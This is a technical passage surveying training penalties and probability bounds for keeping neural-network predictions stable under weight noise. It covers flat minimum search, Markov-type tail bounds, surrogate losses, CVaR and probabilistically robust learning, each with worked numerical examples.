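The training objective in *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) already combined a tolerated output change with first-order sensitivities. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for weights that could be specified imprecisely without much effect on the network's outputs. They expected such networks to be simpler and to perform better on new data. They had presented a first version at a conference in 1994.

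Their method, flat minimum search, surrounds the trained weights with a box that extends a distance Δwᵢ in both directions along each weight. Everywhere in the box, the squared change in the outputs must stay below a small constant ε. A larger box means that the weights need less precision, so training minimises the squared error plus a coefficient times −Σ log Δwᵢ, which falls as the volume of the box grows. For outputs o₁ to o_K, the method limits the size of the box with a first-order condition on each input,

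Σₖ ( Σᵢ |∂oₖ/∂wᵢ| · Δwᵢ )² ≤ ε

and fixes its shape by requiring every weight to contribute equally, so that (Δwᵢ)² · Σₖ(∂oₖ/∂wᵢ)² is the same for all i. The absolute values make the first condition a worst case, in which no two errors cancel.

With a single output and n weights, the two conditions give Δwᵢ = √ε/(n|gᵢ|). In the linear model with gradient (3, 4) and a tolerated change of 1, the box extends 1/6 in each direction along the first weight and 1/8 along the second. At the corner where both errors are positive, the output changes by 3/6 + 4/8 = 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 falls outside this box in 29% of draws, but changes the output by more than 1 in only 4.6%. Most draws outside the box change the output by no more than 1 because one error is large and the other is small or has the opposite sign.

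For one output, the flat minimum search penalty reduces to Σ log |gᵢ| plus a constant that contains ε, so the tolerance ε has no effect on the penalty's gradient. In contrast, τ strongly affects the gradient of the change probability. The two objectives can also rank networks differently. Sensitivities of 0.1 and 10 have a smaller product than 3 and 4, so they give a lower flat minimum search penalty. However, the output's gradient is twice as long (10 instead of 5), and the change probability at τ = 1 is 32% instead of 4.6%. The flat minimum search penalty falls a lot when one weight becomes almost irrelevant, even if the output becomes more sensitive to another.

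The experiments show this tendency to discard weights. In a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten networks with flat minimum search and ten without. The method left one useful hidden unit, whose incoming weight had reached the permitted maximum of 30 in absolute value. Networks trained with the method came within 0.25 percentage points of the best possible error rate, 9.27%, while the ordinary ones were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. On three stock-market tasks, flat minimum search had the best average score, but on one of them it beat weight decay by only 43.62 to 43.49. These experiments used very small networks and measured performance on new data, so they don't directly show that predictions became more stable under weight noise.

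Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argue that training makes the linear approximation more accurate. As the box grows, the method reduces the activations and slopes of the units, which reduces the second derivatives of the outputs. Their argument assumes smooth activation functions with bounded derivatives, so it doesn't cover ReLUs switching on or off. They also note that boxes aligned with the weight axes may underestimate the size of a flat region.

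### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, studied why language models trained with two optimisation algorithms, Muon and AdamW, respond differently to fine-tuning. They used a margin-to-spread ratio, h/κ, which avoids gradients by comparing the correct logit with all the wrong ones. Here h is the correct logit minus the average wrong logit, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong logits. For the cat picture with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5, h is 1.0, κ is 0.5 and the ratio is 2.

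The theorem concerns a linear memory, a single weight matrix that scores every candidate answer to a query. Let s² be the variance that the weight noise adds to the gap between the correct answer and a wrong one, averaged over the wrong answers. The expected share of wrong answers that still score below the correct one is at least

h² / (h² + κ² + s²)

The proof picks a wrong answer at random and treats its gap to the correct answer as a single random quantity with mean h and variance κ² + s². It then applies Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a mean and a variance, so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.

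The bound is loose for the three-class example. With input (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, s² is 0.5, and the bound guarantees that at least 57% of wrong answers score below the correct one, while the exact figure is 87%. Without noise, both wrong answers score below the correct one, but the bound still guarantees only 80% because it treats the spread between their scores as uncertainty.

A high share also doesn't ensure that the correct answer stays ranked first, since a single rival can displace it. Li, Gai and colleagues note that the bound is useful for judging whether it stays first only when the squared ratio is much larger than the number of candidates. For 100,000 candidate tokens, the ratio would have to be well above 316.

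The evidence from real language models is correlational. Li, Gai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of 72 models with 30 million to 600 million parameters and measured how much noise it took to raise the loss on held-out text by a set amount. Models with a higher ratio tolerated more noise, with a rank correlation of 0.83. However, the ratio doesn't always rank Muon and AdamW correctly. Muon models trained on little data had the higher ratio, but in a separate comparison at a fixed noise level, their loss rose more than that of the AdamW models. The ratio doesn't measure how sensitive the logits are to the weights, so two models with the same ratio can have very different change probabilities.

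## Markov's inequality and sharper tail bounds

The Gaussian formula for the change probability assumes that the network is nearly linear over the range of the noise. Markov's inequality does not need this assumption. It gives an upper bound on the probability that a quantity is large using only the quantity's average, which a program can estimate by sampling the noise and can differentiate with respect to the weights. However, the bound is often several times the true probability.

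### Replacing a probability with an average

Let X be a random quantity that is never negative and let t be a positive number. The ratio X/t is at least 1 when X ≥ t and at least 0 otherwise, so it is never below an indicator that equals 1 when X ≥ t and 0 when X < t. The average of the indicator is the probability that X ≥ t, and therefore

P[ X ≥ t ] ≤ E[X] / t

Applying Markov's inequality with X = D and t = τ gives the first bound below. Since D exceeds τ exactly when D² exceeds τ², applying it with X = D² and t = τ² gives the second.

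P[ D > τ ] ≤ E[D] / τ

P[ D > τ ] ≤ E[D²] / τ²

A developer can therefore replace the change probability in the ideal objective with either bound, which gives the penalties λE[D]/τ and λE[D²]/τ², averaged over the training inputs. If the average of E[D²]/τ² over the inputs is 0.03, the average change probability is at most 3%. Each bound holds even if the noise is large, correlated or non-Gaussian, as long as the average in it is finite. The steps are elementary, but apparently no paper uses them to build a training penalty for weight noise, so this derivation is new.

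The second penalty has a simple form when the noise is small. To first order, the change in logit k has variance σ²‖gₖ‖², where gₖ is the gradient of that logit. Adding up the logits gives E[D²] ≈ σ²‖J‖², where J is the Jacobian and ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The penalty becomes

λσ²‖J‖² / τ²

which is a penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. If the weights have different noise levels, each squared entry of J gets its own weight's variance in place of σ². With several outputs, E[D] has no equally simple formula, but it is at most the square root of E[D²], or about σ‖J‖.

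For the earlier example of a single ReLU with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, the penalty is λσ²(u² + v²)/τ², which is exactly weight decay. In larger networks the penalty differs from weight decay, because the sensitivity to one weight depends on the inputs and on the weights in other layers. In a single linear layer, the sensitivity depends only on the inputs, so changing the weights cannot reduce the penalty.

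### Sampling the change or differentiating the Jacobian

A program can estimate E[D²] by drawing ξ, running the network with weights w + ξ and comparing the result with the output at w. It then differentiates the squared distance. With one draw per training step, this roughly doubles the work. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), which penalises changes in prediction under input noise, likewise needs no extra computation beyond its noise samples. In *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) found that a couple of input noise samples per image were enough in practice. Weight noise is slightly harder to sample, because each image in a batch can easily have its own input noise, but a separate copy of the weights for each image would take a lot of memory.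 A program would usually apply one draw of weight noise to the whole batch, so an unlucky draw affects every image in it.

Computing ‖J‖² directly takes one backward pass per logit, and finding its gradient with respect to the weights takes a second round of differentiation. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) describes this double backpropagation for the Jacobian with respect to the inputs, along with a method based on random projections that needs less computation. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) uses the Frobenius norm because writing its square as a trace leads to an efficient algorithm.

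Random projections also work for the weight Jacobian. The program multiplies each logit of each image in the batch by its own random sign, sums the results and takes the gradient of the sum with respect to the weights. The squared length of this gradient equals, on average, the sum of ‖J‖² over the images, because the cross terms have random signs and cancel. This takes one backward pass, plus differentiating through that pass, however many classes there are. For a single image and a network with one output, the squared length is exactly ‖J‖², whereas a single noise draw gives an estimate of E[D²] whose standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean.

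A third method works for some networks. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) computes the spread of the output under Gaussian input noise with forward passes alone. It passes the noise variance through the squared linear parameters of the first part of the network. A version for weight noise would have to add new variance at each layer.

Sampling includes effects that the Jacobian misses. For the ReLU with a weighted sum of −0.2, the Jacobian penalty is zero, but some draws switch the unit on, so E[D²] is about 0.063. The sampled penalty therefore pushes the unit further below its threshold.

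Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, give evidence that missing second derivatives matter in training. They penalised the length of the loss gradient, which also requires differentiating twice. On the ImageNet photographs, networks with ReLUs and networks with GELUs, a smooth alternative, both reached 76.8% accuracy without the penalty. Raising the penalty's coefficient to 0.1 increased accuracy with GELUs and reduced it with ReLUs. Dauphin and colleagues then changed only the second derivative that the software used, adding an artificial one to the ReLU and removing the GELU's, and found that this controlled how well the penalty worked. The experiments measured accuracy on new images rather than stability, but the same second derivatives are missing when a developer differentiates ‖J‖² in a ReLU network.

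### How the tolerance drops out

With one fixed tolerance τ for all inputs, λE[D²]/τ² is just E[D²] multiplied by a constant. Setting λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, for example, gives the same penalty as λ = 4 and τ = 1. The penalty therefore ranks two networks the same way at every τ, even though a different τ can reverse their ranking by true change probability.

Suppose weight noise always changes network A's output by 0.5, but changes network B's output by 2 in 4% of draws and not at all in the rest. At τ = 1, the change probability is zero for A and 4% for B, so A is better. At τ = 0.4, it is 100% for A and still 4% for B, so B is better. The average squared change is 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, so the penalty favours B at both tolerances. The average change also favours B, since it is 0.5 for A and 0.08 for B.

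The tolerance can still influence the result when the developer chooses λ. The developer can train with several values of λ, count how often D exceeds the real τ for each network, and keep the best one. But the developer can only choose among networks that the penalty has produced, so if training always moves towards B, no value of λ will produce A.

Tying the tolerance to each input's margin changes how heavily training penalises different inputs. If the developer sets τ to m/√2, the Euclidean limit for a margin of m, the penalty for an input is 2λE[D²]/m². The penalty for an input with a margin of 0.01 is then 10,000 times as large as for one with a margin of 1 and the same average squared change.

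Capping each input's bound at 1 also restores the role of a fixed τ, because τ then determines which inputs reach the cap. The penalty becomes λ·min(1, E[D²]/τ²), and the capped bound is still valid because no probability exceeds 1. But the penalty has no gradient for inputs at the cap, so it does nothing to stabilise the predictions that change most.

The developer can instead cap each draw before averaging, which gives the bound E[min(1, D²/τ²)]. This bound is never larger than the capped average, and an input still gets a gradient from the draws in which D is below τ. For the linear model with input (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, whose output has a standard deviation of 0.5, capping each draw lowers the bound at τ = 1 from 0.25 to 0.23.

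### Which inputs the penalty favours

Without a cap, the bound can exceed 1. It then gives no information about the probability, but its gradient still affects training. For the single ReLU with σ = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, the weights u = v = 1 give a bound of 0.08 and a true probability of 0.0004. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the bound is 4 and the true probability is 0.62. The penalty's gradient with respect to u is ten times as large in the second case, which is useful here because the network can compute the same output with smaller weights.

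On a varied dataset, the penalty may apply this extra force to inputs that training can't stabilise. For example, with τ = 1, an input whose output has a standard deviation of 0.5 has a true change probability of 4.6%, while one with a standard deviation of 5 has a probability of 84%. If training reduces each standard deviation by a tenth, both probabilities fall by a little under two percentage points. The second-moment bound falls by 0.0475 for the first input and by 4.75 for the second, so the second improvement reduces the penalty 100 times as much.

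The bound also ignores the shape of the distribution. If 100 logits each have independent noise with standard deviation 0.05, the average of D² is 0.25, as in the linear model, so the bound at τ = 1 is also 0.25. But D stays close to 0.5 because the errors average out across the logits, and the probability that it exceeds 1 is practically zero, compared with 4.6% in the linear model.

Markov's inequality for P[D ≥ τ] is an equality only if D is always 0 or τ. Some hardware faults come close to this. If a memory cell jumps between two values in 5% of evaluations, and each jump changes the output by 1.05, the second-moment bound at τ = 1 is 5.5% and the true probability is 5%. Gaussian noise instead spreads the changes over a continuous range, and much of the average comes from changes below the tolerance.

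The gap widens as the developer asks for more reliability. To guarantee a change probability of at most 1% with the second-moment bound, the root-mean-square change must be at most 0.1τ, whereas 0.39τ is enough for a single Gaussian output. For a probability of 0.1%, the limits are 0.032τ and 0.30τ respectively. A developer who trains until the bound is low enough may therefore lose accuracy to gain stability that the network already had.

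### Chebyshev, Cantelli and Chernoff

The proof of Markov's inequality works for any positive function ψ that never decreases. Since X ≥ t implies ψ(X) ≥ ψ(t), it gives P[X ≥ t] ≤ E[ψ(X)]/ψ(t). *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) uses this step to bound how often data fall far from their mean. A faster-growing ψ can give a tighter bound when the tail is thin, but it requires more knowledge of large changes.

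Chebyshev's inequality uses the squared distance from the mean. It states that P[|X − μ| ≥ t] ≤ v/t², where X has mean μ and finite variance v, and it requires no other assumption about the distribution. If X is the signed change in a single output and its mean is zero, this is the E[D²] bound. If the noise shifts the output's mean, E[D²] equals v + μ², so the second-moment penalty includes the shift, which a developer who measured only the variance would miss. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a shift of 0.25, the bound at τ = 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

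Cantelli's inequality, which Li, Gai and colleagues used for their margin-to-spread ratio, concerns changes in one direction. For any a ≥ 0, Markov's inequality applied to (X − μ + a)² gives P[X − μ ≥ t] ≤ (v + a²)/(t + a)². The best choice, a = v/t, gives

P[ X − μ ≥ t ] ≤ v / (v + t²)

Cantelli's one-sided bound suits label flips because only a fall in the margin matters. In the two-class example with a margin of 1 and a variance of 0.5, Cantelli's bound is 33% and Chebyshev's is 50%, while the exact flip probability is 7.9%. Cantelli's bound also never exceeds 1, so an input with a very noisy margin cannot dominate the penalty.

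The developer can also apply Cantelli's inequality to D itself when the average of D is below τ. The bound is Var(D)/(Var(D) + (τ − E[D])²), where Var(D) is the variance of D. It equals 0.20 in the linear model at τ = 1. τ no longer factors out, so a fixed tolerance does more than rescale the penalty. However, the bound is a ratio of two estimated quantities, so its estimate is biased when the program uses only a few draws.

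Chernoff's bound uses an exponential. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) describes it as a simple corollary of Markov's inequality and uses it on the way to a bound for whole matrices of Gaussian noise. For any a > 0, P[X ≥ t] is at most E[exp(aX)]/exp(at). If X is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average E[exp(aX)] is exp(a²s²/2), and the best choice of a is t/s². Doubling the result to cover changes in both directions gives

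P[ |X| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2s²) )

The table compares these bounds on the linear model. The last column gives the number of independent draws needed, at τ = 1, for a standard error of 10% of the value being estimated. For Chernoff's bound, that value is E[exp(aX)] at the best value of a.

| Method | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability, by counting | 0.0455 | 0.00006 | 2,100 |
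| First moment, E[D]/τ | 0.399 | 0.199 | 57 |
| Second moment, E[D²]/τ² | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 200 |
| Fourth moment, E[D⁴]/τ⁴ | 0.1875 | 0.0117 | 1,070 |
| Two-sided Chernoff | 0.271 | 0.00067 | 5,400 |

At τ = 1 (two standard deviations), the fourth moment gives the smallest bound, and the Chernoff bound is larger than the second-moment bound. The Chernoff bound becomes smaller than the fourth-moment bound at about 2.6 standard deviations. At τ = 2 (four standard deviations), it is about 17 times smaller than the fourth-moment bound and 93 times smaller than the second-moment bound. At τ = 0.5 (one standard deviation), the exact probability is 0.32. The first moment gives the smallest bound, 0.80, and the fourth moment gives the largest, 3. A high moment can therefore be the worst choice early in training, when predictions may change often.

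High moments need more draws because rare, large changes contribute most of the average. In the linear model, half of all single draws give a D⁴ below 7% of its true average, compared with 45% for D² and 85% for D. A program that uses one draw per step will usually underestimate the fourth moment and occasionally overestimate it by a large factor. The estimates still average to the correct value over many draws, but the gradient is erratic.

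Chernoff's bound is even harder to estimate from draws than the probability it bounds. At τ = 2, estimating the probability to within 10% by counting prediction changes takes about 1.6 million draws, while estimating E[exp(aX)] at the best value of a takes about 890 million. If the output is assumed to be Gaussian, the bound can be computed from the standard deviation alone, but for a single output the same assumption already gives the exact first-order probability, so the bound is unnecessary.

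Chernoff's bound may not exist for a deep network with Gaussian weight noise. In a chain of three or more linear units, the output X is a product of Gaussian weights, so E[exp(aX)] is infinite for every positive a. The second and fourth moments of X are still finite. Measuring the change in class probabilities by total variation distance avoids the problem, because that distance cannot exceed 1.

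A bound with an exponential in it can also be useless because of its constants. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis limit the probability that input noise changes the logarithm of the correct class's probability by more than t. Their bound is

2ᵈ exp( −t² / (8dσ²‖g‖²) ) + 2ᵈ exp( −t / (2dσ²h) )

where d is the number of input values, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and h is the largest curvature of the loss. To first order, the change is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖g‖. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the first term alone falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 7,200 standard deviations. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis use the bound to explain why flat losses give stable predictions and do not train on it.

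### The nearest published uses

*Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution* (Lyu, Wang and Zhou, 2018) applies Markov's inequality to the squared output change under random weight noise, in a proof about errors on new data. The noise in each layer scales with that layer's weights. The proof limits the effect of one noisy layer at a time and allows each of the d layers a failure probability of δ/d. The limit on the output change from each layer is then √(d/δ) times the root-mean-square size of that change. The proof uses δ = 1/2, so this factor is about 4.5 for ten layers. The paper's training loss controls the mean and spread of the margins and has no term for the output change.

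A Gaussian tail bound would reduce the factor of 4.5 to 2.7 and, with δ = 0.1%, a factor of 100 to 4.5. Nagarajan and Kolter can use Gaussian properties in their proof because they freeze the ReLUs. Markov's inequality gives a looser bound, but it doesn't require frozen units, a condition that real networks may violate.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) uses the same algebra for the noise in a variational autoencoder, which rebuilds an input from a randomly sampled code. The paper treats the change in the output as Gaussian to first order, with covariance Σ, and applies Markov's inequality to its squared length. The length of the change exceeds √(2 Tr Σ) with probability at most one half, where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For weight noise, Σ is σ²JJᵀ and its trace is σ²‖J‖², which gives the sensitivity penalty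 derived earlier.

Other work penalises an average prediction change without using Markov's inequality or a tolerance. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) shows that a small weight change ξ alters the class probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½ξᵀFξ, where the Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the weights. Averaged over Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each weight, this is about σ²Tr(F)/2. The KL divergence is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it exceeds a tolerance κ is at most about σ²Tr(F)/(2κ).

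*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) adds Tr(F) to the training loss as a "Fisher penalty" to study how early training affects performance on new data. Like the change probability, Tr(F) doesn't use labels, but it depends on the network's confidence. If each of three logits has independent noise with standard deviation 0.5, the average KL divergence is about 0.072 for class probabilities of 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33, but about 0.005 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Training can therefore lower the Fisher penalty by making the network more confident, without making its logits less sensitive to the weights.

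*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* notes that the exact Fisher matrix requires several backward passes, so it uses an approximation based on the true labels. *G-TRACER* (2023) makes a similar substitution. It blurs the loss with Gaussian weight noise, which adds a trace penalty, and replaces products of Jacobians, which take relatively more computation, with products of loss gradients. Both substitutions save computation but make the penalty depend on the labels again.

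Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis penalise the average KL divergence directly, with noise in the image rather than the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared this penalty with training on the average cross-entropy under the same noise. The penalty gave 68.4% accuracy on noisy images and 72.8% on clean ones, against 65.5% and 67.8% for the average cross-entropy. These results favour penalising the prediction change over averaging the loss, but weight noise may behave differently.

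For squared error, averaging the loss under weight noise almost amounts to the second-moment penalty. Let f be the trained output, y the correct value and Δ the signed change that noise causes. The average loss is

E[(f + Δ − y)²] = (f − y)² + 2(f − y)·E[Δ] + E[Δ²]

If the mean change E[Δ] is zero, the noise adds exactly E[D²], which is the Markov penalty with λ = τ². *Noise Robustness*, a set of online notes, gives the small-noise version, in which the extra term is the noise variance times the squared length of the output's gradient. The middle term disappears when the network fits the data perfectly, and theoretical work often drops it. Dauphin and colleagues found that its counterpart in modern classifiers significantly affects performance on new data.

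This near-equivalence doesn't extend to cross-entropy, which depends on the correct label in a more complicated way. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) uses random weight perturbation to train classifiers for analogue chips. It minimises the average loss, with no tolerance, under Gaussian noise whose variance scales with the size of the weights.

### The 2025 gradient penalty

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Implicit Neural Representations Against Weight Perturbations*, derive a similar-looking penalty but start from the loss. An implicit neural representation is a network that stores one signal in its weights. For a photograph, the network maps each pixel's coordinates to its colour, so any error in the weights damages the stored picture.

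Their aim is to keep the reconstruction loss L, the mean squared error over the pixels, nearly the same after a weight change ξ. They start from the difference |L(w + ξ) − L(w)| and replace it with its first-order approximation, |∇L·ξ|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

|L(w + ξ) − L(w)| ≈ |∇L·ξ| ≤ ‖∇L‖ · ‖ξ‖

The length of the noise is unknown, so they penalise the other factor, the gradient norm, by training on L + λ‖∇L‖. They report better reconstructions under weight noise. Their derivation doesn't use a probability or a tolerance, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is for noise in the worst direction rather than a random one. With a million weights, random Gaussian noise typically changes the loss by about a thousandth of this bound.

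Markov's inequality would relate the same penalty to the probability of a large change in loss. To first order, the loss changes by ∇L·ξ, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖∇L‖, so the average absolute change is about 0.8σ‖∇L‖. The probability that the loss changes by more than τ is then at most about 0.8σ‖∇L‖/τ. A fixed τ again only rescales the penalty's coefficient.

A penalty on the loss gradient weakens as the network fits its data. In the linear model with input (3, 4), if the output equals the correct value, the gradient of the squared error is zero and so is the penalty. Weight noise with σ = 0.1 still raises the average loss by 0.25, and in 4.6% of draws it changes the output by more than 1. The second-moment penalty uses the gradient of the output instead, so it doesn't vanish when the error is zero.

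Zhou and colleagues also get the gradient of their penalty wrong. They give it as ∇L/‖∇L‖ and conclude that training needs only first derivatives. The correct expression, which Dauphin and colleagues derive for the same kind of penalty, is H∇L/‖∇L‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With a single positive weight w and the loss 5w², the length of the gradient is 10w, so its slope is 10, but Zhou and colleagues' formula gives 1.

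In plain gradient descent, Zhou and colleagues' formula would lengthen each step without changing its direction, so it would not steer the network towards weights with a smaller gradient. They don't state whether their results came from this formula or from the correct gradient, computed automatically.

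## Differentiable surrogates and how to train with them

The second-moment penalty has a usable gradient, but a fixed tolerance τ only rescales it. A surrogate applied to each noise draw separately can also have a usable gradient, while depending on τ for more than its scale. It replaces the indicator, which is 1 when the prediction change D exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, with a function h(D) that rises gradually. Training then minimises the average of h(D) over the draws.

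### Why the count has no gradient

Backpropagation computes gradients with the chain rule. For one draw of the weight noise, the gradient of h(D) with respect to the weights is h′(D)·∇D, where h′ is the slope of h and ∇D is the gradient of the prediction change D. When h is the indicator, it is flat on both sides of τ, so h′ is zero for practically every draw and the sampled count has no useful gradient.

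The true change probability has a gradient, equal to the probability density of D at τ times the average of ∇D over draws with D = τ. Only those draws contribute to it, and sampling never produces one. A surrogate lets draws with a range of D values contribute, and its slope h′(D) determines how strongly a draw that changes the output by D affects training.

### Sigmoid, capped ratio and hinge

The sigmoid surrogate is

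h(D) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(D − τ)/s ))

where the width s sets how gradually it rises. It equals one half at the tolerance, and its slope is h(1 − h)/s. With τ = 1 and s = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 at D = 1, about 0.07 at D = 0.5 and about 0.0005 at D = 2. Training therefore hardly reacts to the draws that change the output most.

In the linear model with input (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the output change has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sigmoid averages 0.060, which is above the true change probability of 0.0455. It can also underestimate the probability, because a draw just above τ counts as little more than one half. For the memory cell that changes the output by 1.05 in 5% of evaluations, the sigmoid averages only 3.1%. Doubling the sigmoid gives an upper bound, since the doubled value is at least 1 whenever D exceeds τ.

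The capped ratio min(1, D/τ) needs no correction to be an upper bound on the indicator that D exceeds τ. Its slope in D is 1/τ below the tolerance τ and zero above it, so training reduces changes that are already acceptable and gets no gradient from those that are too large. In the linear model, the capped ratio averages 0.390, only slightly below the bound of 0.399 from Markov's inequality.

The hinge surrogate is

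h(D) = max( 0, 1 + (D − τ)/a )

with a positive width a. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever D reaches τ, so its average is an upper bound on the change probability. Its slope is 1/a for every draw above τ − a and zero below. Unlike the sigmoid and the capped ratio, it keeps a full gradient for very large changes.

Setting a = τ turns the hinge into D/τ, because D is never negative and so the maximum has no effect. Its average is Markov's bound, E[D]/τ, so the best bound in the hinge family is at least as tight as Markov's. The table gives the bound for several widths in the linear model at τ = 1.

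| Width a | Upper bound | Draws with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Markov) | 0.399 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 32% |
| 0.214 (best) | 0.116 | 11.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 7.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.8% |

The best hinge is also tighter than the second-moment bound of 0.25 and the fourth-moment bound of 0.1875. This holds in general because each of those bounds averages a nonnegative convex function of D that equals 1 at τ. Such a function lies on or above its tangent at τ, and that tangent, cut off at zero, is a hinge. For D²/τ², the hinge has a = τ/2. The same argument covers Chernoff's bound, where the gap can be large. At τ = 2, the best hinge gives 0.00017 and Chernoff's bound gives 0.00067, while the true probability is 0.00006.

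At τ = 1, estimating the tighter bound, the best hinge, to within 10% takes about 1,400 independent draws, compared with 200 for the second moment. The program also has to find the best width a, which a simple search can do because the average hinge is convex in 1/a. But choosing a on the same few draws that estimate the bound makes the estimate too low on average. A developer who wants to report the bound should fix a first and then take new draws.

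The surrogates also differ in whether their ranking of networks depends on the tolerance. Network A's output always changes by 0.5, while network B's changes by 2 in 4% of draws and otherwise not at all. A has the lower change probability at τ = 1, and B has the lower one at τ = 0.4. The capped ratio is lower for B at both tolerances. The sigmoid with s = 0.1 ranks the networks correctly at both, giving 0.007 for A and 0.04 for B at τ = 1, and 0.73 for A and 0.06 for B at τ = 0.4. The hinge also ranks them correctly if each network gets its best width.

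### The average over the worst draws

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a quantity over its worst fraction ρ of cases. If the CVaR of D is at most τ, the change probability is at most ρ. If D exceeded τ in more than a fraction ρ of draws, the worst fraction ρ would all have D above τ, so their average would also exceed τ.

A program can compute CVaR without sorting the draws, from the formula

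CVaR_ρ(D) = min over α of { α + E[ max(0, D − α) ] / ρ }

The best α is the value that D exceeds with probability ρ. In the linear model with ρ = 5%, α is 0.98 and the CVaR is 1.17. The CVaR is above a tolerance of 1 even though the true change probability is below 5%, so the CVaR condition is stricter than necessary.

Substituting α = τ − a and rearranging shows that CVaR_ρ(D) ≤ τ is equivalent to the best hinge average being at most ρ. The best hinge bound is therefore the fraction of worst draws whose average change equals the tolerance τ. In the linear model, the worst 11.6% of draws change the output by 1 on average.

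The CVaR condition needlessly sacrifices much less accuracy than the second-moment bound. To keep the change probability of a single Gaussian output at or below 1%, the CVaR condition allows a standard deviation of up to 0.35τ, while the second-moment bound allows only 0.1τ. The exact limit is 0.39τ. For a probability of 0.1%, the CVaR condition allows 0.28τ, also close to the exact limit.

Operations researchers have used CVaR in this way for chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. Van Ackooij, Morales-Poblete and colleagues survey approaches in *Approximating inequality systems within probability functions* and warn that replacing the probability with CVaR can make the constraint so conservative that no solution satisfies it. They also note that smooth replacements for the indicator can become numerically unstable as they approach it. A penalty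 never rules a network out, so it avoids the infeasibility, but a sigmoid with a very small s is still unstable.

### Probabilistically robust learning

The closest published training method adds noise to the input instead of the weights. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train classifiers to stay correct under most small changes to an image. For each image, they take the smallest value that the loss exceeds under at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations, and minimise the average of these values over the images. Because this value is hard to optimise, they replace it with its tightest convex upper bound, the CVaR of the loss.

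Their algorithm alternates between updating each image's α and updating the network. It draws 20 perturbed copies of each image and adjusts that image's α by gradient steps, lowering it if too few copies have a loss above α and raising it if too many do. It then updates the network using only the copies whose loss exceeds α.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. Their strictest measure counts a photograph only if the network correctly classifies at least 99% of its randomly perturbed copies. The table compares four kinds of training. DALE scored highest on this measure among five versions of adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbation it can find for each photograph.

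| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Correct on 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Average loss on noisy images | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method gained 5.65 percentage points over DALE on the strict measure (the paper's text claims more than six) and lost little clean accuracy. Averaging the loss over noisy images, the counterpart of random weight perturbation, barely helped. On digit images, the gains over the best alternative were smaller, at 1.8 points for house numbers and 0.2 for handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack was 0.71%, which confirms that stability under random noise gives no protection against an adversary. Training against an adversary does more for stability under random noise. *PRBench*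 (2025), a benchmark of training methods for such stability, finds that adversarial training often improves it as a by-product.

Robey and colleagues also tried two other ways to emphasise large losses. One uses a high power of the loss, which resembles the higher-moment bound, and the other uses an exponential average, which resembles the Chernoff bound. On CIFAR-10, both scored below ordinary training on the strict measure, at 74.76% and 76.46% respectively. Robey and colleagues report that the exponential version has unstable gradients when its parameter is large.

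It is less clear how much of the main gain comes from concentrating on the worst draws. Robey and colleagues selected ρ from values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to give better results even on the strict measure. They suspect that training is unstable when ρ is small. The arithmetic supports this, because with 20 draws and ρ = 0.01, the worst fraction is a fifth of one draw. At their step size of 1, α falls by 1 if no loss reaches it and rises by at least 4 otherwise. When ρ is above 1, it no longer specifies a fraction of the draws. Instead, α falls at every step, and once it is below all the losses, the algorithm trains on the average loss divided by ρ. The paper's appendix lists the candidate values but not the selected ones, so part of the gain may come from using 20 perturbed copies per image.

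In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) reran the method at fixed values of ρ. On CIFAR-10, training with ρ = 0.01 gave 70.0% on the strict measure and 81.7% clean accuracy, while ρ = 0.5 gave 81.6% and 90.7%. So ρ = 0.01 may not be the best training setting for a developer who wants a 1% change probability.

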